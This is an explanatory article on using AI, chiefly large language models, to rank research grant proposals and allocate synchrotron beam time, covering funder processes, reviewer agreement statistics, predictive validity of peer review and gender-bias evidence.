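# Using AI to rank research proposals and allocate scarce experimental resources

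## How are research money and experimental time shared out, and where could AI come in?

Research funders and large scientific facilities receive more proposals than they can support. Most choose by peer review, in which researchers who know the field read the proposals and judge which deserve funding or instrument time. Some funders now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, mainly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can score, compare or review proposals. An AI allocator is any AI system whose scores or rankings help decide which research gets resources. How much good or harm it can do depends heavily on where in the process it is used.

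### One proposal, from submission to decision

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's largest public funder of research, assesses applications in a fairly typical way. If a chemist applies for three years of funding to study battery materials, staff first check that the application is eligible under the rules of the funding call. An early sift, called triage, may then remove some proposals before full expert review. UKRI announced that from October 2026 it would test a form of triage in which its own staff can reject applications.

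If the proposal has not been rejected, it goes to reviewers, who each score it by correspondence, usually without comparing it with competing proposals. UKRI normally gives them 21 days and asks for a whole number from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional). Scores near the top differ only slightly in meaning, with 4 indicating "minor weaknesses" and 5 "very minor weaknesses".

Suppose the chemist's three reviewers give the proposal a 5 and two 4s. Its average, 4.33, is ordinary. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,267 proposals from four UKRI calls of 2023. In the two calls run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 and 4.34, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 0.9. If one of the chemist's reviewers had scored the proposal one point higher, its average would have risen by a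 third of a point, enough to pass many competitors.

The chemist sees the anonymous reviews and can reply to them. Proposals with low average scores are eliminated, and the rest go to a panel, which compares them and recommends which to fund. In the calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, each panellist read the reviews and gave each proposal a "prescore" from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Some panels use the prescores to discard more proposals without discussion. The panel then meets, agrees final scores for the remaining proposals and ranks them, without knowing how many the budget will cover.

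UKRI staff check the recommendations and an official with the right authority makes the decision, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In the simplest case, UKRI funds proposals from the top of the list down until the budget runs out, and the funding line is where it stops. Where practical, UKRI now prefers a looser system that sorts proposals into three tiers by the panel's scores, according to its *How we make decisions*. The top tier has priority, the bottom tier gets nothing, and UKRI picks from the middle tier with whatever money remains, sometimes at random.

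Not every call has all these steps. When UKRI sets the topic itself, it usually skips the reviewers and relies on a panel alone.

### How a facility shares out instrument time

A synchrotron is a ring of fast electrons that produces intense X-ray beams for experiments at surrounding stations called beamlines. The world has about 30 large synchrotron facilities. *Generic Rolling Access to Synchrotron Radiation Facilities* (Dey, Bagschik and colleagues, 2025) describes how most of them have allocated beam time since the 1990s. Facilities call for proposals two or three times a year, and researchers request anything from a few hours to a few weeks. An outside panel rates the proposals, and the facility schedules experiments based on their ratings and the time available. The average wait from proposal to experiment is about nine months with two calls a year and six months with three.

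This resembles a grant competition with a shorter calendar, but a beamline has a fixed number of shifts in each period, and unused shifts can't be carried over. Changing the equipment between experiments also takes time, so the facility has to group experiments that need the same set-up instead of running them in order of merit. Results also arrive sooner, because a team leaves the beamline with its data, whereas UKRI's research councils keep collecting outputs for at least five years after a grant ends.

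DESY, the Hamburg research centre where Dey and colleagues work, is trying an even shorter cycle on five beamlines. Researchers there can submit proposals at any time and get beam time in about two months. Because proposals no longer arrive together, no single list contains them all, so reviewers give each one an absolute rating within two weeks. A monthly panel then ranks the doubtful and the very large requests against proposals that reviewers have already rated. Proposals just under the cut-off could wait for months while better ones keep arriving. DESY plans to tell these applicants how often earlier proposals with the same rating got time, so that they can withdraw or revise.

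An AI allocator could learn from its mistakes much sooner in a setting like this than in a grant competition, where doing so takes years.

### Why funders are looking for help

Grant applications have risen steeply. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, collected figures from 12 funders. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* These figures imply a rise of about a third in 2025 alone. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

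Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the figures in *Nature*, think generative AI probably caused a significant part of the rise. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can draft a whole application and even submit it. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

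The evidence that this has already happened is circumstantial. The increase began soon after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and applicants do use such tools. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports an analysis of American proposals and awards, which found that LLM use rose sharply from 2023. But researchers can use LLMs to write applications they would have written anyway. Rees and Wilsdon also point to quality, since only 5% of applications fell below the threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Some of that improvement may predate ChatGPT, which launched four years after the baseline. They concede that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" what AI contributed, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

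Other causes are plausible, and some show up in the figures. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) mentions tighter finances, fewer opportunities in some areas, and more pressure on researchers and universities to win particular grants. Researchers are also applying abroad. Naddaf (2025) reported that postdoctoral applications to Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation had risen by at least 20% in a year. Applicants from India and China accounted for the largest share of the increase, and applications from the United States also grew.

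UKRI's low success rate is not due only to the volume of applications. UKRI's *Statistical Publication* shows that applications submitted grew by 35% between 2019–20 and 2025–26, while the number of organisations leading them grew by 51%, so a good part of the growth may come from new entrants. But the number of applications UKRI assessed fell by about a third between 2023–24 and 2025–26, to 19,082, and the success rate still dropped from 27% to 19% because awards fell faster, from 7,606 to 3,567. Awards fell partly because UKRI chose to commit less money in advance. If it had made as many awards as two years earlier, about 40% of the applications assessed in 2025–26 would have succeeded.

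The cause may not matter much to the people who run the process, because someone still has to read the applications. One response is to cap the number of applications from each university, though this moves the sifting to the universities, which may do it less well. Another is distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals. UKRI is expanding both. The remaining option is to let software do some of the reading.

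### What AI could be asked to do

The possible jobs run from clerical work to taking the decision itself.

AI has the least power when it checks applicants and their paperwork, but it can still do harm there. Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reported that the US Transportation Department uses AI to look for links between applicants for research grants and foreign adversaries. The Pentagon also plans automated vetting, after a watchdog found that two overseers were too few for more than 27,000 academic awards. C4ISRNET (2026) described an AI-aided report by a congressional committee that named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors and no federal money. A similar mistake in a funder's check could deny a researcher a grant before anyone had assessed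 the science.

The next step is matching proposals with suitable reviewers. Software used for this influences who reviews each proposal but does not assess the proposals. In UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), the consultancy Technopolis thought this use promising enough for funders to adopt across all their schemes.

An AI system can also summarise, for example by combining several reviews for a panel. A panellist short of time may read little besides the summary, in which case anything the system left out has no effect on the score. The Open University's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi) has been testing this use of AI with UKRI money. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* lists three other roles for AI in the project: triage, acting as a third reviewer, and a set of specialist agents that each score one criterion, such as originality.

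Triage is the first job on this scale in which the software can eliminate a proposal. The Spanish funder la Caixa uses LLMs to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check these before rejecting them. In Britain, CRANE ran a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call and used AI to reject half the applications before any person saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

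Using AI as one reviewer among several may well be safer, though it sounds more ambitious, because two or three human scores dilute a bad AI score. At UKRI, this use is still limited to trials. The funder rejects any review for which a human reviewer used generative AI, even to correct the grammar.

Ranking a whole field of proposals gives an AI system influence over every applicant at once. Researchers have tried AI ranking on past beam-time proposals at one physics facility. UKRI is planning a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about old applications with the decisions people made.

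The last role is deciding alone. None of these funders lets AI award grants with no person involved, but CRANE's software rejected half the applicants on its own. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that, after a backlash, CRANE promised a second look at every application. The name of a tool's role is therefore a poor guide to its power, because a triage tool whose rejections nobody reads has more power over a weak-looking proposal than a ranking tool whose list a panel debates for a day.

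### Comparing two rankings

Most tests of AI allocators ask how closely the machine's order of proposals resembles the experts' order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written rho. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here a panel and an AI system have each ranked five invented proposals:

| Proposal | Panel's rank | AI's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
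|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. For n proposals without ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. If there is money for two proposals, the panel would fund A and B and the AI system would fund B and D, so they share one choice. Two proposals picked at random would have 0.8 choices in common with the panel's pair on average. A rho of 0.3 is better than chance, but in a list this short the outcome is only slightly different from random selection.

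Researchers compare how LLMs and human reviewers rank proposals because comparing raw scores would be misleading. LLMs tend to give high scores that vary little. In one of the funding calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the human reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while those from Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Rank correlation ignores both differences, which is reasonable when a funder only needs to put proposals in order.

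Rho also doesn't account for the funding line, which is a weakness. If the AI system had copied the panel's list but swapped B and C, rho would be 0.9 and a different pair would be funded. If it had instead swapped A with B and D with E, rho would be only 0.8, but the same pair would be funded. A funder that wants to know how many decisions would change needs to count them directly.

### The missing answer key

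All of this measures agreement with experts, which is the same as accuracy only if the experts were right. There is no list of the proposals that deserved funding to check their judgments against.

Thelwall and colleagues explain why such a list is hard to make. Experts often disagree sharply, and in a field with rival schools of thought, a score may depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. Reviewers also tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so a proposal can benefit from being assigned to someone who knows less about its subject.

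Project outcomes are a limited guide to whether a funder chose well. A sound idea for a vaccine can fail because of side effects that nobody could have foreseen, and it would be unfair to count the proposal as a bad one. The National Audit Office adds that transformative results usually come from a small group of outliers, so a funder would have to follow many projects before it could say that one way of choosing beats another. The larger gap in the evidence concerns rejected proposals, which make up about four in five of those assessed at UKRI's latest success rate. Some of those projects may find money elsewhere, but many never take place and so leave no results to compare with those of funded projects.

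Funders deal with this by treating the averaged opinion of several experts, moderated by a panel, as the best available approximation of a right answer. This is a sensible working rule, but it makes any test of an AI allocator ambiguous. When the AI and the panel disagree, either may have missed something. Close agreement doesn't prove quality, because a system that had learned the panel's prejudices along with its judgement would also score very well. Even at a synchrotron, where staff can tell within weeks whether an experiment produced good data, they can do so only for the experiments that were given time.

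## How far do expert reviewers agree with one another?

Funders treat the averaged opinion of experts as the best available answer, but those opinions differ a lot. In the four UKRI calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the average correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals was 0.24. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two such reviewers would put a random pair of proposals in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

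Larger studies report similar figures. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the part of UKRI that funds social science. The correlation between reviewers was about 0.2. Differences between proposals accounted for only 17% of the variation in scores, a share known as the reliability of a single review. The rest was variation among reviewers of the same proposal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated this reliability at between 0.18 and 0.29.

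One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reported very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who assessed each proposal for these European Union grants. But scores there were generally high, and reviewers who give almost every proposal a good mark will agree closely without telling a funder much about which proposals are better. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were also closer together than at the other three, but reliability was the lowest because scores hardly differed between proposals either.

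When agreement is this weak, a proposal can lose funding because of one reviewer it happened to get. In the ESRC data, 56% of proposals with four strong reviews won funding, against 22% of those with three strong reviews and one weak one. Some of the weak reviews will have spotted real faults, so Jerrim and de Vries made a fairer comparison using reviewers whom applicants had nominated. These reviewers were reliably generous, and 59% of them gave the top score, compared with 17% of independent reviewers. Proposals with two strong independent reviews won funding 54% of the time when the third review was strong and came from a nominated reviewer, and 27% of the time when it was weak and came from an independent one. The comparison is still imperfect because an independent reviewer's low score carries some information, but the correlation of 0.2 suggests that it carries only a little.

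### Studies that include only good proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* reports no agreement at all, either in the scores or in the written critiques. All 25 projects had won NIH money, some at the first attempt and some after revision, so the reviewers had to tell excellent applications from good ones.

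Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected to drawing conclusions about peer review from a sample that leaves out weak proposals. Reliability compares how much proposals differ with how much reviewers disagree. Without the weak proposals, the differences between proposals shrink but reviewers disagree as much as before, so reliability falls towards zero. In a set of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability of a single review was 0.34, and that of an average of three was 0.61. When they kept only about the top 70% of applications, the estimate for a single review dropped to zero. They also noted that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual statistical methods can return exactly zero when the true value is higher. For Pier's data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14.

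The objection is sound, but Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration exaggerates it because they picked the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. An application could make the cut because one reviewer gave it an unusually generous score, and its scores would then disagree. If quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, new reviewers reading the top 70% of NIH applications would still agree at about 0.26. Pier's team did recruit new reviewers, so the narrow range of quality may not fully explain their result, although 25 applications are too few to be sure.

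The objection supports using peer review to find weak proposals. It gives less support to using peer review for decisions near the funding line, because a funder that supports one applicant in five has to choose among proposals that most reviewers like. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* tested this with a hypothetical cut-off score. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Some of that gap comes from the scale, since "fundable" covered scores from 1.0 to 1.9 and "unfundable" covered 2.0 to 5.0, but the result still fits the NIH evidence. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), Pier's team suggested using review to remove the weaker proposals and then drawing lots among the rest.

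### Does it help if reviewers talk?

Panel discussion might reduce some of this disagreement, since members can correct one another's mistakes. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested this with 42 experienced NIH reviewers in four panels. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications, 16 of which the NIH had funded on first submission. Three panel members scored each application in advance. The panel then spent about 15 minutes on each application it discussed, after which every member gave a final score.

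Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was -0.05 between panels, so the members of each panel had come to agree on a view that other panels didn't share.

Part of the convergence comes from the NIH's rules, under which the rest of the panel is expected to score within the range set by the three assigned reviewers. The researchers also saw panel members challenge one another over what a score meant, for instance when a reviewer's comments sounded harsher than the score they gave. Panels that spent longer on this converged more, but four panels are too few for that correlation to prove much. Erosheva's objection also applies to the finding of zero agreement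 between panels, but it can't explain why agreement within panels was so much higher.

Other evidence on discussion is mixed. Pier and colleagues describe a study by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), who randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels and gave both the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable. At ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, panellists did agree more after discussion. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, found that two panellists put a pair of proposals in the same order 56–57% of the time before discussion and 63–71% afterwards. But no second panel judged the same proposals, so nobody knows whether discussion improved the rankings or just moved them towards the views of the most persuasive members.

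UKRI panellists' prescores correlated at 0.38, well above the 0.24 for reviewers, even though the panellists scored only shortlisted proposals. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists may use the scale more consistently. The panellists had also all read the same reviews and seen the same scores, which would make their prescores more similar whatever the proposals were like.

To test how far reviewers agree, Cole and colleagues (1981) had a second set of reviewers assess 150 applications to the National Science Foundation, in a classic experiment described by Jerrim and de Vries. The new reviews would have changed about a quarter of the funding decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made purely by chance.

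NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has done the same with research papers. In 2014 its organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (26%). When they repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%. These rates are fairly low because most submissions were rejected by both committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half in each year. A paper reports finished work, whereas reviewers of a proposal must also guess whether the work will succeed. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that studies of major funders consistently find lower agreement on grants than on journal papers. The choices of two grant panels would therefore probably overlap no more than those of the NeurIPS committees did.

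### Noise, and disagreement about what matters

Some of this disagreement can reflect different priorities rather than error. Suppose one reviewer gives the chemist's battery proposal a 6 because a cheaper battery would be useful, and another gives it a 3 because the chemistry is routine. They may both be right about the facts but disagree about what the funding should achieve. Funders ask for several opinions partly to get differences like this, and Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement could mean the reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. The difference would be error if the second reviewer gave a 3 because she was tired or had misread the budget.

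The easiest noise to remove from review scores is habitual harshness or leniency, because a funder can adjust for each reviewer's usual level. Hamilton reports that Pier's reviewers were each consistent in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, but differed widely from one another. Removing such differences through better training or statistical correction may do little to reduce overall disagreement. In the Norwegian data, adjusting every score for the reviewer's own average would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

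Reviewers also disagree with their own earlier scores. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* had reviewers rescore the same proposals after two weeks and found only moderate consistency, which differences in values between reviewers cannot explain.

Most of the disagreement in Norway came from how particular reviewers judged particular proposals, where random error is hard to distinguish from principled differences of opinion. Specialists disagreed 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Specialists may be aware of more open questions on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest cases. More thorough reviewing was associated with about 6% less disagreement, which suggests that some of the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness.

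Whether reviewers disagree because of noise or principle may make no difference to an applicant, since either way the decision depends on who reviews the proposal. But it affects what a funder should do. Averaging more opinions reduces noise, but it hides disagreements of principle. A proposal with two 6s and two 2s has the same average as one with four 4s, though funding it is a very different bet. If reviewers differ because they weigh usefulness and originality differently, the funder can set the weights itself. UKRI plans to test a version of this in which each funding call has its own weights for excellence and for the call's strategic aims.

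### What more reviewers would buy

How much averaging helps follows from the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With UKRI's r of 0.24, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.72/1.48, or about 0.49. With ten reviewers, it is 2.4/3.16, or about 0.76, just above the 0.75 that researchers often call good. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per proposal to reach that level.

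The last column of the table shows what reliability means for funding decisions, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that two separate groups of reviewers each fund the top fifth of the same proposals.

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average | Choices the two groups share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 61% |

Random selection would give 20%. With three reviewers, which ESRC's *Peer review process* describes as typical, more than half the winners would change if the funder repeated the review with different reviewers. With ten reviewers, about two in five would still change. These figures also depend on the share of proposals the funder can support. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) shows that the rate of wrong choices varies with both this share and reliability.

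The formula assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. A prejudice they all share doesn't average out, and ten reviewers with the same prejudice will only look more reliable. The formula also doesn't work for reviewers whose scores contain almost no information. At the ESRC, scores from nominated reviewers correlated at only 0.07 with those from independent ones.

Each extra reviewer improves reliability less than the one before. The second raises it by 0.15 and the tenth by 0.02. At UKRI's latest volume of applications, one more reviewer for each would mean about 19,000 more reviews a year, or roughly 9,500 working days if a review takes half a day. Going from three reviewers to ten would occupy about 300 researchers full time. The extra reviewers would also be hard to find. In the years that Jerrim and de Vries studied, the ESRC approached about five people to get three usable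 reviews, and at that rate ten reviews would take about 17 invitations.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* points out that low agreement among reviewers caps the agreement any other system, including an AI, can reach with them. The cap is the square root of the reviewers' reliability, so it is higher than the reliability itself. A system that perfectly predicted the average score of an unlimited number of reviewers would correlate at 0.49 with a single UKRI reviewer and 0.70 with the average of three. An LLM that correlated at 0.24 with individual reviewers would be as good as one more reviewer, though still well below the cap. The best LLM that Thelwall and colleagues tested fell slightly short of 0.24.

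### Letting applicants review one another

Distributed peer review is one way to get ten reviews per proposal without hiring reviewers. ALMA has used it for most proposals since 2021 and for nearly all since 2022. Each applicant team names one member as a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals and comments on each. If the reviewer doesn't submit the rankings and comments, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. Reviewers can later read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings, but they never meet, and they change only 6.5% of the ranks. ALMA then combines each proposal's ten ranks.

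The change spread the work across more people without reducing the total. In 2018, 146 panellists wrote about 14,100 reviews, or 97 each. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote about 15,900, or 14 each. Students and junior researchers now take part, which they rarely did on panels. When Carpenter and Corvillón had reviewers rate anonymous comments by others, comments from students and junior researchers were rated as highly as those from senior scientists. Reviewers rated 54% of all comments as high quality and 10% as low. With ten reviews per proposal, an applicant has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one low-quality review.

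Reviewers in ALMA's new distributed review system disagree about as much as its panellists did before discussion. Two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order 56–57% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, similar to the ESRC's. About 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank, compared with the 41% expected from random ranking. Carpenter and Corvillón also used old panel scores to simulate how panellists would have ranked sets of ten proposals. The typical spread of ranks was 2.63 places under distributed review, 2.59 for panellists before discussion and 2.40 after it. By this measure, meeting to discuss the proposals reduced panellists' disagreement by about 7%.

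The kinds of proposal that did well and the range of topics near the top also stayed much the same. This is good evidence that distributed review doesn't disrupt the general pattern of awards. It can't show whether individual decisions got better or worse, because ALMA never put the same proposals through both systems. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it switched, and the study did not track what discoveries came from the chosen observations.

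Applicants who review one another's proposals might mark down their rivals. At ALMA the incentive is weak, since a reviewer sees ten proposals out of about 1,600 and can barely improve their own proposal's chances. In a grant call with 30 applicants, a dishonest reviewer could gain much more by marking down ten of them. This is a reason to keep the method for large calls, and UKRI intends it for "suitable high-volume opportunities". UKRI bases its expansion of the method on trials by the ESRC and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which it described as promising without giving figures. It is also working on the method with funders in the United States, Germany and Canada.

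## Do human review scores pick the best research, and whom do they disadvantage?

Even when reviewers disagree a great deal, their average score can help predict which projects will turn out well. Researchers call the accuracy of these predictions predictive validity. The largest studies use data from the NIH, which converts panel scores into percentiles. An application at the 5th percentile scored better than about 95% of those the same panel reviewed, so lower percentiles are better.

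### Two analyses of the same grants

Li and Agha (2015), in *Science*, followed more than 130,000 research project grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those papers and the patents that drew on them. Compared with other grants from the same panel and year, a grant whose review score was about 10 percentile points worse (one standard deviation) received roughly 20% fewer citations. Some of that gap could arise because reviewers favour famous applicants, whom other scientists cite whatever they publish. But among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, the gap was still 15%.

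Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the 102,740 of these grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH rarely sets its funding cutoff above the 20th percentile. They split the grants into a more cited half and a less cited half. A grant from the more cited half had a better percentile than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Percentiles explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

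Both results can be right, because one concerns averages and the other concerns individual grants. In Fang's sample, each percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants at the 5th percentile received about 96 more citations on average than grants at the 15th. That is a large difference, since the average grant in the full data had 291. But citations vary so much between grants that predictions based on the percentile were typically off by about 600. A funder that makes thousands of awards therefore gains something by following the scores, but an applicant at the 15th percentile who loses to a rival at the 5th has little reason to believe that the rival's project will do better.

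The two analyses also cover different ranges. Li and Agha included grants with scores that would have no chance of funding today, and they found the steepest differences among the very best scores. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 paper, concludes that the two studies together show a signal in the top 2% and essentially none between 2% and 20%. This probably goes too far, because Fang and colleagues tested whether the grants at each percentile differed significantly from all those with worse scores, including those with only slightly worse scores. If outcomes decline gradually, that test finds no significant difference at any percentile, even if the two ends of the range differ.

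### The projects nobody saw

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, object to testing peer review this way. They worked for the NIH office that manages most of its reviews, so they had an interest in the answer, but their main point is standard in statistics. Only funded projects have results. Of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, the NIH funded 17.4%, and 97% of those had percentiles of 30 or better. Leaving out the weak candidates, which statisticians call range restriction, makes a score's correlation with success look small, just as it lowers the measured agreement between reviewers.

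Their example is a test for trainee pilots. Scores correlated at 0.64 with passing flight school across everyone tested, but at only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. Anyone who saw only the second figure would have thought the test nearly useless.

A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without the restriction. If r is the correlation among funded projects and U is the spread of scores among all applications divided by the spread among funded ones, the estimate is

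rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

The figures from Fang and colleagues imply a correlation (r) of about 0.09 between review scores and results. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation across all proposals is about 2.1 times that of the top fifth (this ratio is U), and the corrected correlation is about 0.19. That would be about twice as strong as the uncorrected figure, but still weak. The correction assumes that scores relate to results in the same way below the funding line as above it, which nobody has been able to observe.

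The few low-scoring projects that get funded can't fill the gap, because they aren't typical of low-scoring projects. About 15% of the awards that Lindner and Nakamura studied went to applications that would have lost on score alone. NIH staff chose these as unusually promising and often negotiated changes before funding them, so the funded project was better than the one the reviewers had scored. Li and Agha's data fit this account. Among the 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, worse scores were associated with more citations. This selection makes peer review look less predictive than it is, but the citation pattern also suggests that staff sometimes recognise good projects that the panel missed.

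Economic stimulus money made a somewhat cleaner comparison possible by letting the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 projects below its usual funding line, alongside 458 above it. Wang (2026) recounts in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that the two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars. The grants below the line were smaller and shorter, and failing to find a difference between groups of this size doesn't prove that they were equal. Still, we would expect this result if scores near the line carry little information.

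Wang avoids range restriction by studying conference papers, which exist whether or not reviewers accept them. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected submissions. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have added if it had room for 10% more papers. Those with the highest average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from the rejections. With room for only 1% more, the advantage was 10.7 points. Average review scores therefore helped predict citations even among rejected papers. However, Wang could trace later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and judging a finished paper is easier than judging a proposal.

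### Why citations are a poor answer key

The other main weakness of these studies is that nearly all of them measure success by citations. Lindner and Nakamura point out that scientists choose references partly to persuade readers, and that they cite studies with strong positive results far more often than equally relevant studies that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations report results that other laboratories could not reproduce. A careful trial showing that a common treatment doesn't work could benefit patients more than any of these papers and still collect few citations.

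This error can skew the results in either direction. Random variation in citations makes good reviewing look worse than it is. But reviewers and citing authors belong to the same community and tend to like the same topics, so a correlation between scores and citations could reflect shared taste rather than foresight.

Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test of predictive validity at the NIH would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores, and that nobody has yet run one. Even so, the overall conclusion about peer review is fairly stable. A systematic review of 105 studies, cited by Wang and by Hesselberg and colleagues, called it at best a weak predictor of later performance.

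### Gender: the Swedish fellowships and after

The best-known evidence that errors in review scores disadvantage some applicants more than others comes from Sweden. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) used freedom of information law to obtain the scores of 114 applicants for medical research fellowships. Of the 62 men and 52 women who applied, 16 men and four women won. Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's productivity, for example by adding up the impact factors of the journals they had published in (roughly, the number of citations a journal's average paper gets in a year). They then estimated how the score for scientific competence depended on productivity, gender and other characteristics.

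Men received review scores 0.21 points higher than equally productive women, on a scale from 0 to 4. To make up the difference, a woman needed 64 more impact points, or about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 impact points, so a woman had to be around 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score. Applicants with ties to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher, even though that member took no part in scoring them.

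Sandström went back to the archived records. In *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, he reports that he could reproduce the original calculations but that the gender effect largely disappeared once he allowed for differences between committees and fields. Wennerås and Wold had included the committee in their model, which adjusts for some committees being stricter. But they counted an impact point as worth the same everywhere, although laboratory scientists publish often in international journals while researchers in social medicine often used national ones. In the description of his dataset, *Reproducibility* (2024), Sandström goes further and says that the bias ran against men after he normalised the data. If reasonable choices of model can remove or reverse an effect, 114 applicants spread over 11 committees are too few to settle it. The same applications have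 since served as a test of AI scoring, in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*

Larger and newer datasets mostly show small gender gaps in success rates. Ginther (2022) found few cases in the United States where women were at a disadvantage. Women were more likely than men to win funding from the National Science Foundation and equally likely at the NIH, but 3% less likely in the European Union. RoRI analysed over 70,000 applications to eight funders and found no clear difference. A meta-analysis described in Washington State University's *Gender gap found in research grant award amounts, re‑applications* (2023) found a larger gap in award size, with averages of about $342,000 for women and $659,000 for men. These averages reflect field, seniority and the amount requested as well as reviewers' decisions.

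RoRI warns that equal success rates don't prove that reviewers are fair. If universities hold women to a higher standard when hiring, the women who get far enough to apply for grants will be stronger on average than the men, and a fair panel would fund them more often. Adjusting for past publications may not solve this, because earlier discrimination may have affected those too.

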